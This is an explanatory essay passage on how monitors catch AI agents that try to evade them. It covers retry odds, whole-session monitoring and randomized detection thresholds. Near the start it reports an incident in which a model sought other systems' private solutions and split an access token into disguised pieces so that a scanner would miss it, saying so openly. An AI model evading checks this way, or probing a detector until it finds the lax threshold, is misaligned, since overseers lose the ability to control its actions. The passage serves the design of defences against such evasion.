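When a detector blocks an agent, the agent often learns why and can try something else within seconds. Predators also adapt to their prey, but they get no explanation of why it fled. In another incident that OpenAI describes, its long-running model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it found an access token, a kind of password, in the model's code. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the code ran. It openly said it was doing this to get past the scanner.

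A modest miss rate also becomes serious when an agent can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the detector, a persistent agent would eventually succeed. Stopping the agent after three refusals in a row would reduce its chance of success to 43%. In practice, the detector would often give the same answer to similar attempts, so an agent that repeated itself would succeed less often than this, and one that found a blind spot would succeed more often.

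OpenAI's main answer was to have its new monitor examine the whole session instead of one action at a time. Several actions that each look acceptable may together be good evidence of a violation, just as many T cells can be more reliable than one. Suppose four independent actions are each three times as likely in a session that is heading for a violation as in a harmless one. Together they are 81 times as likely, and seeing all four would raise the chance of a violation from 0.1% to 7.5%. If the monitor detects a possible violation, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI reported no serious evasions in the first few weeks, but it had made the first version deliberately cautious and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

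A defender can also make the threshold unpredictable. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) studied this for industrial plants, where an attacker might send false sensor readings just small enough to avoid an alarm. Suppose false alarms do 6 units of harm under a strict threshold and 1 under a lax one, while an attacker can do 2 units of harm unnoticed under the strict threshold and 10 under the lax one. If the attacker knows the threshold, the total harm is 8 with the strict one and 11 with the lax one. If the defender instead chooses at random, using the strict threshold 80% of the time, false alarms do 5 units of harm on average. The attacker can do 2 units of harm safely, or attempt 10 with a 20% chance of escaping notice, which also averages 2. The total is then 7, less than with either fixed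 threshold.

This works because the attacker gains nothing if caught. An agent that loses only a few seconds when the detector refuses an action could keep trying until it met the lax threshold, so a random threshold would also need a strict limit on repeated attempts.
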